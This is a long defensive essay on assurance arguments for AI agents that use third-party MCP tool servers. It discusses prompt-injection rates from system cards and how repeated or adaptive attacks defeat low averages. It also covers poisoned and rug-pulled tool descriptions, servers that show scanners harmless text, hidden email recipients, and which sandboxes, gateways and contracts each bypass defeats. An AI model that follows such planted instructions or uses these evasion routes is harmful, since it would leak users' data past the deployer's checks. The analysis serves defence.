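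An example email server has 10 faults at release, each causing two failures before it is fixed, and has been used for a total of 1,000 days. The guaranteed minimum is 2.718 × 1,000 / (10 × 2), or about 136 days between failures. If an upgrade adds five faults and has been in use for one day, the new faults alone limit the guarantee to 2.718 × 1 / (5 × 2), or about 0.27 days (six and a half hours). The upgraded server may run for months without failing, but its record of use no longer guarantees this.

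The guarantee recovers slowly. After another 1,000 days of use, the ten old faults contribute at most 20/(2,000e) failures a day and the five new ones at most 10/(1,000e), which together bring the minimum back to 136 days. Corelight's server changed its dependencies about every two days. If each change brought even one new fault and nobody else ran the same combination of packages, the guarantee would never rise much above three days.

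Because t adds up over all users, a deployer can rely on others for some of it. If 500 organisations run a new version continuously, it gains 1,000 days of use in two days. Waiting a week or two before installing a routine update therefore has some value, if the other users have the same dependencies, use the server in similar ways and report its failures. Bishop and colleagues also suggest trying new versions in less critical applications first. For example, a company could use the new email server for internal reminders before it handles customers' mail.

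None of this covers a publisher who turns hostile. The theory assumes that each fault was there from the start and causes failures at a steady rate, however much people have come to trust the server. A publisher can wait for that trust and then release a malicious version, so a long clean record doesn't make the next version any safer. If users never notice a failure, such as a hidden copy of an email, d has no upper limit and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

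### Recording and signing tool definitions

Several programs apply trust on first use to tool definitions, which means they record what a server offers when it first connects and treat any later difference as suspicious. mcp-context-protector, a free program described in Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, sits between the host and the server. It records the server's configuration and blocks any change until a person approves it. Kraishan recommends that hosts do the same for the hostnames of remote servers and the hashes of packages, and ask for consent again when a hostname changes.

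Another approach is to run a separate scan. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) describes one that a small company runs every morning. It requests the tool list from each server, searches the text for suspicious instructions and compares each tool's hash with the approved hash. The text search caught all 20 poisoned tools that the company had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. The test was small and the company wrote the poisoned examples itself, so the results are weak evidence that the search would catch attacks worded differently. The hash comparison doesn't depend on wording, because any edit changes the hash.

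The daily scan has two gaps that a program between the host and the server avoids. A server could change a definition an hour after a scan, and the agent would use the new definition for 23 hours before the next one. A server can also show different text to different clients. Deadbugz changed its descriptions only after a client's third call, so a scanner that lists tools without calling them would probably have seen the harmless text every day. The comparison is more reliable if the host makes it on the same connection the agent uses, each time a definition arrives and before the model reads it.

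Comparing hashes also flags trivial differences. In Bharti's study, 34 of the first 781 apparent changes came only from spaces that one program had removed before hashing and another had not. Whoever sets up the comparison should standardize the text's format before hashing. The person approving a change should see the old and new wording side by side, because people soon start approving a bare warning that "the tool has changed" out of habit.

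The main weakness of trust on first use is that it records a server as good even if the server was malicious from the start. Workloft admits this about its own scan. The record shows that nothing has changed since the first connection, but someone still has to establish that the definition was acceptable then. A deployer can reduce the risk by recording the definition at the end of a review, after testers have called each tool many times.

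Signed definitions would let the host identify who approved a tool's text even on a first connection, which a recorded hash cannot do. Trail of Bits lists a proposed protocol extension, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, that would add OAuth-based signatures. If a publisher signs each definition, the host can reject text from an impostor or from an intruder who has broken into the server but doesn't have the publisher's key. As with a signed package, though, the signature doesn't show that the content is harmless, and it doesn't reveal changes in the code behind the definition.

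### Events that reopen the argument

Pins and recorded hashes are useful only if somebody acts when they no longer match. The assurance argument should therefore list in advance the events that reopen it:

| Event | How the deployer can find out | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New tool definition | The host compares hashes | Tests of how the model uses the tool, and approval of its inputs |
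| New code or dependencies | The installed packages no longer match the lock file | Code inspections and test results |
| New host | The address differs from the recorded one | Who receives the data, and in which country |
| New owner | Announcements, or changes to the publisher's account or domain | Any reliance on the publisher's identity or past conduct |
| Disclosed flaw | A daily search of vulnerability databases for each listed package | Any claim that the flaw could make false |
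| Expired review | The calendar | Everything that nobody has rechecked since |

OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, guidance from a software security non-profit, adds warning signs that the deployer can watch for while the server runs, including calls to unknown domains and sudden changes in how an agent behaves.

A change of owner is the hardest of these to detect, because a publisher can sell a project or hand over an account without changing any files. Bharti counted 778 times that a server disappeared from the official registry and later returned. Most of these disappearances were probably brief technical failures. In 43 cases the server's entry had changed, but the data did not show whether its owner had also changed. A deployer who depends on a particular publisher can ask it at each review whether anyone else now controls the account, the domain or the package.

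When reopening the argument, the author can keep any evidence that the change doesn't affect. If a new definition of `send_email` adds an input called "context" but the package hash is unchanged, the 300 test calls still show how that code handled recipients, but the author needs to reconsider what the model might put in the new input. If the code has changed, the author has to repeat the tests, even if the definition is identical.

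The deployer should also decide beforehand what happens to the tool during the review. If the review concerns a new definition or package version, the host can usually keep using the approved one, though a remote server may no longer offer it. If a flaw is disclosed in the approved version, the company may have to switch off the email tool until it has a fix.

### What remains for a remote server

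A deployer that uses a remote server can pin its hostname and tool definitions but not its code. A test may therefore reach a different program from a real call made in the same minute. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the July revision lets any machine in an operator's pool answer any request. While the operator is installing an update, a tester's call might reach a machine running the new version, and the clerk's next call might reach one still running the old version.

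The deployer can still compare replies over time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, developed a method for this:

1. While the server is trusted, the deployer sends it a large set of test inputs and stores the replies.
2. The program removes details that change anyway, such as timestamps.
3. Later, it sends a random selection of the same inputs and compares the new replies with the stored ones.
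4. If they differ too much, it refuses to use the tool.

Random selection matters because a dishonest operator could learn a fixed set of tests and make the server answer them correctly. If a replacement's replies differ from the original's on a share φ of the test inputs, the chance that m randomly chosen tests all miss the difference is about (1 − φ)^m. With 64 tests, a replacement that differs on one input in ten would escape detection about 0.1% of the time, and one that differs on one input in a hundred about 53% of the time.

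In an experiment with 16 agent tasks, the researchers replaced tools with versions that returned some wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose stored tests did not cover the altered behaviour. The agent's measured success rate was 100% both with and without the check, so a deployer who monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

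Changed replies are common enough to need investigation, but they often have innocent causes. For eleven weeks, the researchers repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers installed at fixed versions. Seven tools changed their replies. Three of them reported the weather, and one recommended documentation from an outside service that had probably changed. The other three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation because a library they depended on was not pinned. An eighth apparent change came from a renamed folder on the researchers' own computer.

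The method also misses real changes. When Chen and colleagues applied a fixed rule with at most 32 tests per tool to the final round, it flagged only three of the seven changes. Three of the four it missed had only one stored test each. More tests would help, but they take time and can have side effects. For example, a deployer testing an email tool would have to send the test messages to its own mailboxes.

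The email assistant's tool server could begin secretly copying customers' mail without changing any of its replies. Comparing replies would catch a server that began rejecting valid addresses or returning false confirmations, but it would not catch the copying. An author could truthfully write that from 1 to 30 November 2026 the tool definitions matched the approved ones on every request, and that the daily test calls returned the expected replies. Neither statement establishes which program handled the company's email that month, or what else that program did with it.

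## Limiting harm when the server cannot be trusted

A deployer who can't establish what the email server does with customers' mail can still limit the harm it could do. One barrier is the model's resistance to instructions that a server plants in its tool descriptions or replies. The other is containment, meaning limits that the deployer enforces outside both the model and the server. A resistant model follows planted instructions less often, but its resistance doesn't affect what the server's code does with an email. Containment can support claims that stay true even if the server's publisher is hostile, though these are usually narrower than the claims the deployer wants to make.

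### How often models follow planted instructions

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The cards separate direct attacks, which a user types into the chat, from indirect attacks, which reach the model in something it reads, such as a tool server's reply. Models do much worse against indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October results for that model, direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks 2.87%.

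The table lists the main indirect results from 2026. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder reported those for Claude Opus 5. The others come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the German consultancy ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Cross.

| Model and month | Attacks | What the rate counts | Success rate |
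|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, with safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
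| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security company Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browsing the web | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over the tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Instructions hidden in documents and other content | Share of scenarios | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's indirect tests | Overall rate | 2.87% |

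Models are improving. On Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But the table isn't a ranking, because one model can score very differently on different tests. Opus 5 has rates of 0% and 2.0% in the table, but 4.8% in ctsd's comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on known attacks through connectors, but only 0.910 (a 9% failure rate) on a harder test of searching and calling functions. Agents use tool servers by calling functions, so an author who cites only the perfect score would be choosing the wrong test.

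If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of attempts, an average scenario has about 0.8 successes in 200 attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, about one scenario in 240 has any. Anyone citing the figure should check which the system card means.

These scores may not carry over to poisoned tool descriptions. TechRepublic's list of places where planted text can arrive includes emails, web pages, files, code repositories and tool responses, but not tool descriptions. An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, tested poisoned descriptions using 353 tools from 45 real servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* reports that MCPTox attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time and that every model refused fewer than 3% of them. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. A newer benchmark, *COPEX* (2026), compares models more fairly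 by keeping the rest of the agent fixed.

Researchers disagree about how much the host matters. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling* concluded that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but it tested all but one of its seven hosts with the same model, which is too little variation to establish this. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites contrary evidence, including a study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. It also cites an experiment in which one method of rewriting prompts as a defence helped some models and hurt others, so a deployer should repeat its tests after changing models.

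The seven-host study found that five of the hosts did not check tool descriptions before giving them to the model. The hosts Claude Desktop and Cline showed users every input before a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so they could easily approve a call without noticing stolen data at the far end of a line.

### Why a low average does not limit an attacker

Suppose testers try n attacks, and attack i succeeds with probability pᵢ. The published rate is the average:

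(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Any attacker can buy access to the same model, practise in private and then use whichever attack works best. The deployer can therefore infer little about that attack's success rate from the average across attacks.

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is compatible with two very different situations. Every attack might work 2.87% of the time. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds would then be

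1 − (1 − 0.0287)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 24 attempts and 95% at 103. A poisoned tool description gives the attacker one attempt with every request, so a busy assistant could face 103 attempts in a day. The same rate could also mean that 2.87% of the attacks work every time and the rest never do. Repeating a failed attack would then not help, but an attacker who found a working one would always succeed.

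The results for Opus 4.6 lie between these extremes. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, so the one-attempt rate understates a persistent attacker's success by a factor of more than four. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain, so some attacks kept failing however often the testers tried.

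Attackers can also adapt their wording to what failed before. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites AdapTools, an attack program that chose its tools and wording this way and succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed attacks. System cards with 15 or 200 attempts partly account for persistence, but an attacker can keep going after the testers stop. The 0% result in 129 browser scenarios has the same limit. Even if attackers picked their scenarios at random, the 3/n rule for tests with no successful attacks would allow a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

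A resistant model is still worth having because it makes successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out. But even a model with a perfect score would not have protected users from postmark-mcp. The server's code copied emails without planting any instructions, so the model would have called it like any other server.

### Limits that the deployer can enforce

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA advises organisations to treat every tool call as a potentially high-risk action. It recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones and grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool and a health records tool don't share a zone. It prefers local servers for private data. This is sensible for containment, because a deployer can confine only programs that run on machines it controls.

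The table applies five limits to an email tool. Each claim assumes that the limit itself works, which is why each needs evidence.

| Limit | Claim that holds however the server behaves | Evidence | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the process | The server cannot open files outside its own folder | A test program in the same sandbox tries to open planted files and fails | The server cannot attach a document unless the host supplies it |
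| Restrict outgoing connections | The server can connect only to listed addresses | The test program tries other addresses, and the network refuses them | New features fail until somebody adds the addresses they need |
| Give the server its own narrow credential | The credential allows sending but not reading mail | The mail provider refuses an attempt to read the mailbox | The assistant cannot search earlier emails through this server |
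| Check inputs and replies in a wrapper | No call with an extra input or unapproved recipient reaches the server | Testers submit forbidden calls, and the wrapper blocks them | Some unusual but legitimate emails fail |
| Keep untrusted text away from decisions | Text from a server cannot change who receives an email | Engineers trace every path from that text to the recipient field | The assistant cannot use a new address that it reads in a support ticket |

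The NSA names operating system features that can isolate a server, such as AppContainer on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux. Isolation also helps when the publisher is honest but the code is faulty. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account of building an agent platform, cites more than 30 vulnerabilities that researchers reported in MCP software in the first sixty days of 2026. Thirteen of them allowed a tool's input to run as a command or program code. Inside a sandbox, an attacker's command could still reach the server's own data and credentials, but not the user's other files.

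The NSA suggests restricting connections with a filtering proxy, a program through which all outgoing traffic must pass. InfoQ gives a sample rule for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. The rule allows encrypted web traffic to every address beginning with 10, about 16.8 million addresses, although a comment in it describes the rule as allowing only the internal services that the server needs. It also allows name lookups, which a malicious server can sometimes use to leak small amounts of data. InfoQ adds that some Kubernetes installations accept such a rule without enforcing it. A copy of the settings is therefore weak evidence that connections are restricted, and whoever writes the assurance argument should ask for a log of refused connections.

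A flaw in Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud let an attacker obtain the server's access token. If the attacker entered a malicious web address in place of an Azure resource identifier, the server sent its token to that address, and the attacker could then use everything the token gave access to. Microsoft released a fix in March 2026. Until a deployer installed it, a token with narrow permissions would have limited the damage, and an allow-list for outgoing connections could have blocked the request. Narrow credentials are less convenient because somebody has to create, renew and revoke one for each server. The NSA describes a case involving GitHub's server in which users gave the tools blanket access, and a malicious tool could copy private code into a public project.

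A wrapper is a program between the host and the server that checks what passes in each direction. The NSA advises checking inputs against the expected format, range and size, and treating every reply as untrusted, even from a server that has passed a review. It also suggests scanning replies for forbidden keywords, but an attacker can avoid this by rewording. Restricting replies to a fixed form is a stronger protection. An email server only needs to report whether the message was sent, so the wrapper can replace its reply with either "sent" or "failed". The deployer can also write the tool description and withhold the publisher's version. No text from this server then reaches the model, so tool poisoning through it is impossible, even if the model would follow malicious instructions.

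That doesn't work for a tool whose purpose is to return text, such as one that reads support tickets. For these tools, the deployer can split the work between two models. The first has no tools. It reads the ticket and fills in a short form with an order number and a category from a fixed list. The second can send email, and it receives the form but never the ticket. Planted instructions could still produce a wrong category, but they couldn't supply a new recipient. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Agentic AI* that existing ways of separating data from instructions don't address attacks that persist over many steps. For example, the separation would fail if the first model also wrote free-text notes to a memory that the second model later read.

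### Requiring a proof before each call

Most wrappers apply rules that somebody wrote in advance. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a stricter design in which the agent has to prove that each call is acceptable:

1. The people involved write down, in a formal language, conditions that must always hold.
2. For each tool, they write a model of what it can do, including every reply it might return.
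3. When the agent wants to call a tool, it submits a proof that the call keeps all the conditions true.
4. A program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only route to the tools, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

In one example, an agent arranges a family's holiday. It may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and tries to do so. The Airlock blocks the call because no valid proof exists for that recipient. The Airlock doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack. For the office assistant, a similar condition could limit recipients to addresses in the customer records.

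Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every possible agent, including a hostile one, and they have checked the theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Measured attack rates cannot support a claim that strong. However, the guarantee depends on the tool models being accurate. If the model for `send_email` specifies delivery only to the named recipients, but the server adds a hidden one, the Airlock will accept a correct proof and the hidden recipient will still get a copy. The design protects the company from a misled agent, but the server's honesty remains an assumption, which the company has had to state explicitly.

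It is uncertain how much functionality agents lose under such a contract. Somebody has to write the conditions and tool models, and an agent can't make a harmless call if it can't find a proof for it. The paper lists the design, its guarantees and the computer-checked proofs as contributions, but not a measurement of the share of ordinary tasks that agents complete under the contract. A deployer would have to test this on its own work.

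### The email tool inside its limits

Suppose the company runs the email server locally and adds the limits one at a time. With no limits, the server can read the clerk's files and saved passwords. Isolation prevents this if the company also installs the package inside the sandbox, since some packages run code during installation. But the server can still copy every message it sends.

Next, the company allows the server to connect only to the mail provider. The server can no longer upload copies to a machine the publisher owns, but it can still add a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did, because the extra copy travels through the permitted provider as ordinary email.

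The company then removes the server's access to the provider and routes its mail through a gateway that the company runs. The gateway compares the recipients of each outgoing message with those in the call that the host approved, and refuses any others. This stops hidden recipients, but the publisher could still place an order and become a customer. The server could then hide other customers' messages in the text of an email to the publisher, whose address is among the approved recipients.

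Comparing the whole message with the approved call blocks that route too. But the gateway then has the recipient, the exact text and the connection to the provider, so the company could send the email without the third-party server. For this tool, fully containing the copying leaves the server contributing almost nothing to the job the company installed it to do.

The company can do much less to limit harm when the server is remote. The text is on the operator's machines, which have their own connections, and no sandbox or proxy at the company affects them. The company can only send the server less information. For example, the email could tell the customer that there is news about her order and ask her to log in to read it. The operator would still learn her address and that she is a customer, and the email would be less useful to her.

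| Harm | Local server with all the limits | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files on the clerk's computer | Removed by isolation | Not possible through the server itself |
| Reading other mail in the company's mailbox | Removed, since the server has no credential for it | Removed by a credential that only allows sending |
| Misusing text that the company sent it | Removed only if the gateway compares whole messages | Remains |
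| Returning false results | Remains, but the gateway's log can expose it | Remains, but the provider's log may expose it |
| Abusing an authorised action | Altered text removed by comparing whole messages, harmful but approved emails remain | Remains |

A server can return a false result without stealing any data. It could discard a message and report it as sent, and the wrapper would pass "sent" to the model. To detect this, the company needs a record that the server doesn't control, such as the mail provider's log. For a tool that looks up exchange rates or checks bank details, the company needs a second source, which may cost as much as the first.

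Abuse of an authorised action is harder to detect because each step may be within the rules. A remote server could email the right customer but change the bank account number for her payment. The agent can also cause this kind of harm. Lotfi and colleagues describe a hospital agent that speeds up several discharges, each for a good reason, that together breach the required observation time. An email assistant that has read false stock data could tell 1,000 customers that their orders are late, and every message would pass the recipient check. A limit of 50 emails an hour would support the claim that no more than 50 customers receive a wrong message within an hour, but it would also delay genuine notices if 1,000 orders really were late.

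### When the gateway is also a third-party component

Deployers often buy their gateways and wrappers or build them from third-party libraries, so they may only be swapping one unverified component for another. The new one may be more dangerous, since a central gateway can hold the credentials for every server and read every call.

Recent flaws support this objection. Six of the vulnerabilities that InfoQ counted in early 2026 were in tools for developing and managing MCP systems. One such tool, MCPJam Inspector, let anyone who could reach it over the network install any tool server without a login. The InfoQ engineer's team found that its testing software was open to an internal network in the same way. LiteLLM, the library whose compromised release stole credentials, also sits between an application and the services it uses. The NSA describes proxies designed for MCP as limited and still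 maturing, and urges caution in using them with sensitive data.

The objection is strongest against a large gateway with many functions. A program that compares two lists of recipients can be short enough for the company to write itself, read in full and test with every kind of input it accepts. The engineers know exactly what it should do, but they can never list everything a hostile email server might try. Operating system sandboxes and ordinary network proxies are third-party software too, but they have a long record of use outside MCP. A deployer can also test directly whether they block a forbidden file or connection.

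Several limits are better than one only if they can fail separately. If the recipient check, the provider's credential and the logs all sit in one gateway, an intruder who takes it over can send the copies and delete the evidence. Keeping the logs on another system at least preserves a record of what was sent. The gateway also needs its own entry in the inventory, with a version, a hash and a named owner, because the claim about hidden recipients now depends on its code.

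## Writing the argument

A finding such as "300 test calls, no extra recipient" becomes part of an assurance argument when the author attaches it to a claim. The author may choose a modest claim that the finding supports well, or an ambitious one that it hardly supports at all. Claims about a tool server usually take one of four forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. This is the version we run.
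2. An inspection of this version found no such fault.
3. The tool does nothing beyond its description.
4. Whatever the tool does, the harm stays within this limit.

The fourth form is the strongest because it has to hold even if the publisher is hostile. It can still be easier to support than the third, since the evidence concerns limits that the deployer set up and can test.

### What each form needs

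| Claim | Evidence | Local copy | Outsider's remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the version we run | A hash comparison at every start, covering the libraries too | Within reach | Out of reach, unless the operator can prove what its machines run |
| An inspection found no such fault | A dated test or code review with a known error rate | Within reach | Only for faults that affect the replies or reach a log the company can read |
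| The tool does nothing beyond its description | An account of every effect that the code and its libraries can have | Realistic only for small programs | Out of reach |
| The harm stays within this limit | Tests of the limit, and evidence that nothing bypasses it | Within reach for many harms | Only for harm that depends on what the company sends or permits |

For the first form, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each server publish a signed record for every tool:

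record = Sign(H(definition) ‖ version ‖ timestamp ‖ dependencies)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the items. Before each call, the host checks the signature, compares the definition and the dependencies with the approved ones, and refuses any version older than the last. Like other signed definitions, this stops an intruder who lacks the publisher's key but not a dishonest operator, because the record contains no hash of the server's code. An operator could give stronger assurance with remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware provides evidence of which program it is running. Ciliberto and colleagues use this to let both parties check Airlock, their program for controlling an agent's tool calls.

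The second form depends on how well the inspection separates good servers from bad ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here c is the claim, e is the evidence, and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that the email server adds no hidden recipients, and the evidence is 300 clean test calls. A server that copied every message would almost certainly have failed the test, so the measure is close to 1 for that kind of server. A server that copies only messages containing the word "invoice" would pass every test if none contained that word, so both probabilities are 1 and the measure is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against putting numbers on these probabilities,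 and think "low" or "high" is enough to expose weak evidence.

Many designs take the third form for granted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes MCP servers as "trusted to implement their declared capabilities honestly", although it advises hosts not to trust the data they return. A programmer can start from that assumption, but anyone writing an assurance argument has to support it. Shi and colleagues' study of Python servers suggests that it would fail for roughly one described tool in eight, mostly without malice.

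A limit supports the fourth form only under certain conditions. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows that a gate (a program that can refuse an agent's calls) gives an exact guarantee if every relevant call passes through it and the facts it checks are still true when the call runs. Because a gate can't make anything happen, it can support "no supplier's bank details leave by email" but not "every supplier receives a notice".

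### Phases and evidence profiles

Bishop and colleagues build the justification for a system containing SOUP in five phases. Applied to a tool server, they look like this:

1. Preliminary: the author states what has to be true of the whole system, before anyone chooses a server.
2. Architectural: for each candidate design, engineers list the dangerous failures of every component and the defence against each.
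3. Implementation: tests and analyses show whether the team built the defences as planned.
4. Installation: the deployer sets up fault reporting and prepares work-arounds, because it usually can't repair the server itself.
5. Operational: staff check whether the assumptions hold in use, and the author revises the argument after each change.

The second phase matters most for third-party tools because the company can still easily reject a server at that point. A company that connects the server first and writes the argument afterwards will be tempted to fit the claims to whatever evidence it has.

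Bishop and colleagues also recommend an evidence profile for every SOUP component. The profile, which other projects in the organisation can reuse, summarises test results, analysis of the code or development process, field experience and any assessment by a trusted third party. It may also record the component's size, stability and total time in use. The profile of a closed remote email server would contain no code analysis, only some tests from outside, field experience with unknown versions and perhaps a directory's label.

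The profiles in the safety case for DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises on explosive dusts, were also thin. They consisted mainly of a large user base and the supplier's track record, with fault histories for only two products. The developers made up for this with separate defences against each failure. The programming language Prolog might have produced faulty code, so they checked the result with static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests. Microsoft Visual Test, which automated user-interface testing, might have missed failures, so people also tested by hand. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, ran its own tests as well.

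An author can copy this layout for an agent, listing each outside component in its own row with its dangerous failures and whatever would catch them. The reliance on a large user base is harder to carry over, because DUST-EXPERT's developers were guarding against accidents, not a hostile publisher.

### Bought-in software in other industries

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, expands SOUP as "software of unknown provenance". The French medicines regulator's study of device software (ANSM, 2016) groups SOUP with development tools, much as DUST-EXPERT's developers did. IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer to identify each SOUP item by its title, maker and version. For devices that could injure someone, the manufacturer must also state what the device needs from the item and review the faults the supplier has published. A company using a closed remote server could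 not meet even the first requirement, because it doesn't know which version is running.

Carmakers face a different problem, since a supplier may develop a part before anyone knows which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, calls this a safety element out of context. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier writes down justified assumptions in place of the missing information, such as how quickly the rest of the vehicle will react. The carmaker then has four jobs, according to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*:

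- Check that the target system satisfies the supplier's assumptions.
- Check that the part's specification matches what the system needs.
- Verify that the part runs correctly on the target.
- Test the part inside the system.

Tool servers would also benefit if their publishers wrote down what they assume the deployer will do. An email server's publisher could state, for example, that it assumes the host checks recipients. A tool description is no substitute, because it tells a model when to use the tool and leaves out these assumptions. However, Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, found that ambiguity in written assumptions makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the supply chain.

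UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of methods largely to its author. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. A guide from the British standards body (BSI, 2025) similarly lists common assumptions with metrics for testing them. This approach suits agents well because an assumption measured daily is much more useful than one recorded once and never checked again.

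Regulators have also dealt with products that can't meet the usual standard. *Justifying Digital COTS Components When Compliance Cannot Be Demonstrated*, by Guerra, Chozos and Sheridan, addresses this for nuclear power plants, where assessors had typically treated compliance with a standard as a sign of adequate safety. In air traffic control, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) starts with the safety requirements and reaches the evidence only in its fourth step. That order makes it harder to choose a claim to fit a vendor's brochure.

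### Contracts between modules

Large safety cases consist of modules, each containing the argument for one part of the system. Ye and Kelly (2004), in *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications*, use a contract to connect an application's module to the module for a bought-in component. The contract is a table that lists what the application needs from the component, how much assurance it needs and in what conditions, beside what the component's evidence can support. If the component changes, the safety case author can check whether the two sides still match.

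Ye and Kelly give the example of a program that helps engineers decide whether a damaged military aircraft can fly. It relied on a commercial database, and a single database fault could make the program understate the risk. They rated such faults at the highest of four criticality levels. Each independent layer of protection would have lowered the level by one, so an integrator who can't get better evidence about a component can instead reduce how much depends on it.

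They expect a direct match to be rare, because outsiders can't see enough of a black-box product to establish strong claims about it. The integrator then has to make up the difference. For a vendor's remote email server, the contract might look like this:

| The application needs | The vendor supports | The company makes up the difference by |
|---|---|---|
| The message reaches nobody except the addressee | A description, without evidence | Leaving out anything whose disclosure would do serious harm |
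| The software doesn't change unannounced | Nothing | Relying on no test of an earlier version |
| A failed delivery produces an error | Test results from one day | Comparing the replies with the mail provider's log |

Ideally the vendor would supply a module, a component safety case that customers could build on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers of the most advanced AI models don't provide these either. Whoever writes the argument for an agent therefore often has no module for the model or the tools.

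### What proof-carrying contracts prove

The proof-carrying contracts that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026 are a much stricter version of the same idea, because every tool call needs a proof that it keeps the agreed conditions true. Their central results build on one another:

- The conditions hold in the system's records at every moment, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. This requires a sound proof checker, an Airlock that runs as designed, a safe starting state and coverage.
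- The conditions also protect the world outside the records. This additionally requires fidelity and adequacy.
- The protection holds for every possible agent, if the agent can act only through the Airlock.

Coverage means that the formal model of a tool allows for everything the tool can do to the records. Fidelity means that the records remain a true description of the world. Adequacy means that whenever the records are true and satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended. If w is the state of the world, s the records, ρ(w, s) the statement that s truly describes w, and C the contract's conditions, adequacy is

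ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⟹ Safe(w)

Their model for sending a document d to a recipient r shows where evidence has to come in. It allows the record of disclosures to grow by that one pair at most:

Sent(before) ⊆ Sent(after) ⊆ Sent(before) ∪ {(d, r)}

Suppose the email server adds a hidden recipient. If the records include the extra disclosure, coverage fails because the model didn't allow for it. If the records omit it, fidelity fails because they no longer describe what happened. The theorem is still correct in both cases, but it doesn't apply to this system. The theorem gives the fourth form of claim about the agent by assuming something close to the third form about each tool.

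An author could avoid this problem with a more pessimistic model, in which any document given to the email server may reach anyone. Even a hostile server satisfies that model, so coverage needs hardly any evidence about the vendor. But if the contract forbids disclosure to strangers, the agent can then prove compliance only for calls whose content strangers may see, so it can no longer send most ordinary emails.

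Ciliberto and colleagues propose an assurance case that marks each remaining condition with at least one of the following: a proof, a named party who commits to maintaining the condition, measures such as monitoring that reduce the risk, or an explicit decision to accept the risk. They warn that a service's promise to take responsibility for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the service behaves correctly.

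### An invoice agent

For example, an invented company uses an agent with three tools to handle suppliers' invoices. A third-party document reader, frozen at version 4.2.0 and running locally in a sandbox, extracts the figures from each invoice. The company's own ledger matches the figures to a purchase order and pays the invoice. A vendor's remote server then emails the supplier to say when the money will arrive.

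The first draft of the top claim was that the agent pays suppliers correctly and keeps their data confidential. That claim is true only if the reader and the email server do nothing beyond what their descriptions cover. The company can't show this for either, so the author replaced the claim with a narrower one.

**Top claim.** From 7 December 2026 to 5 March 2027, whatever the reader, the email server or the model does, the agent:

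- pays only accounts on the approved supplier list;
- pays no more than €20,000 a day without a person's approval;
- sends the email vendor nothing except a supplier's email address, a purchase order number and a payment date.

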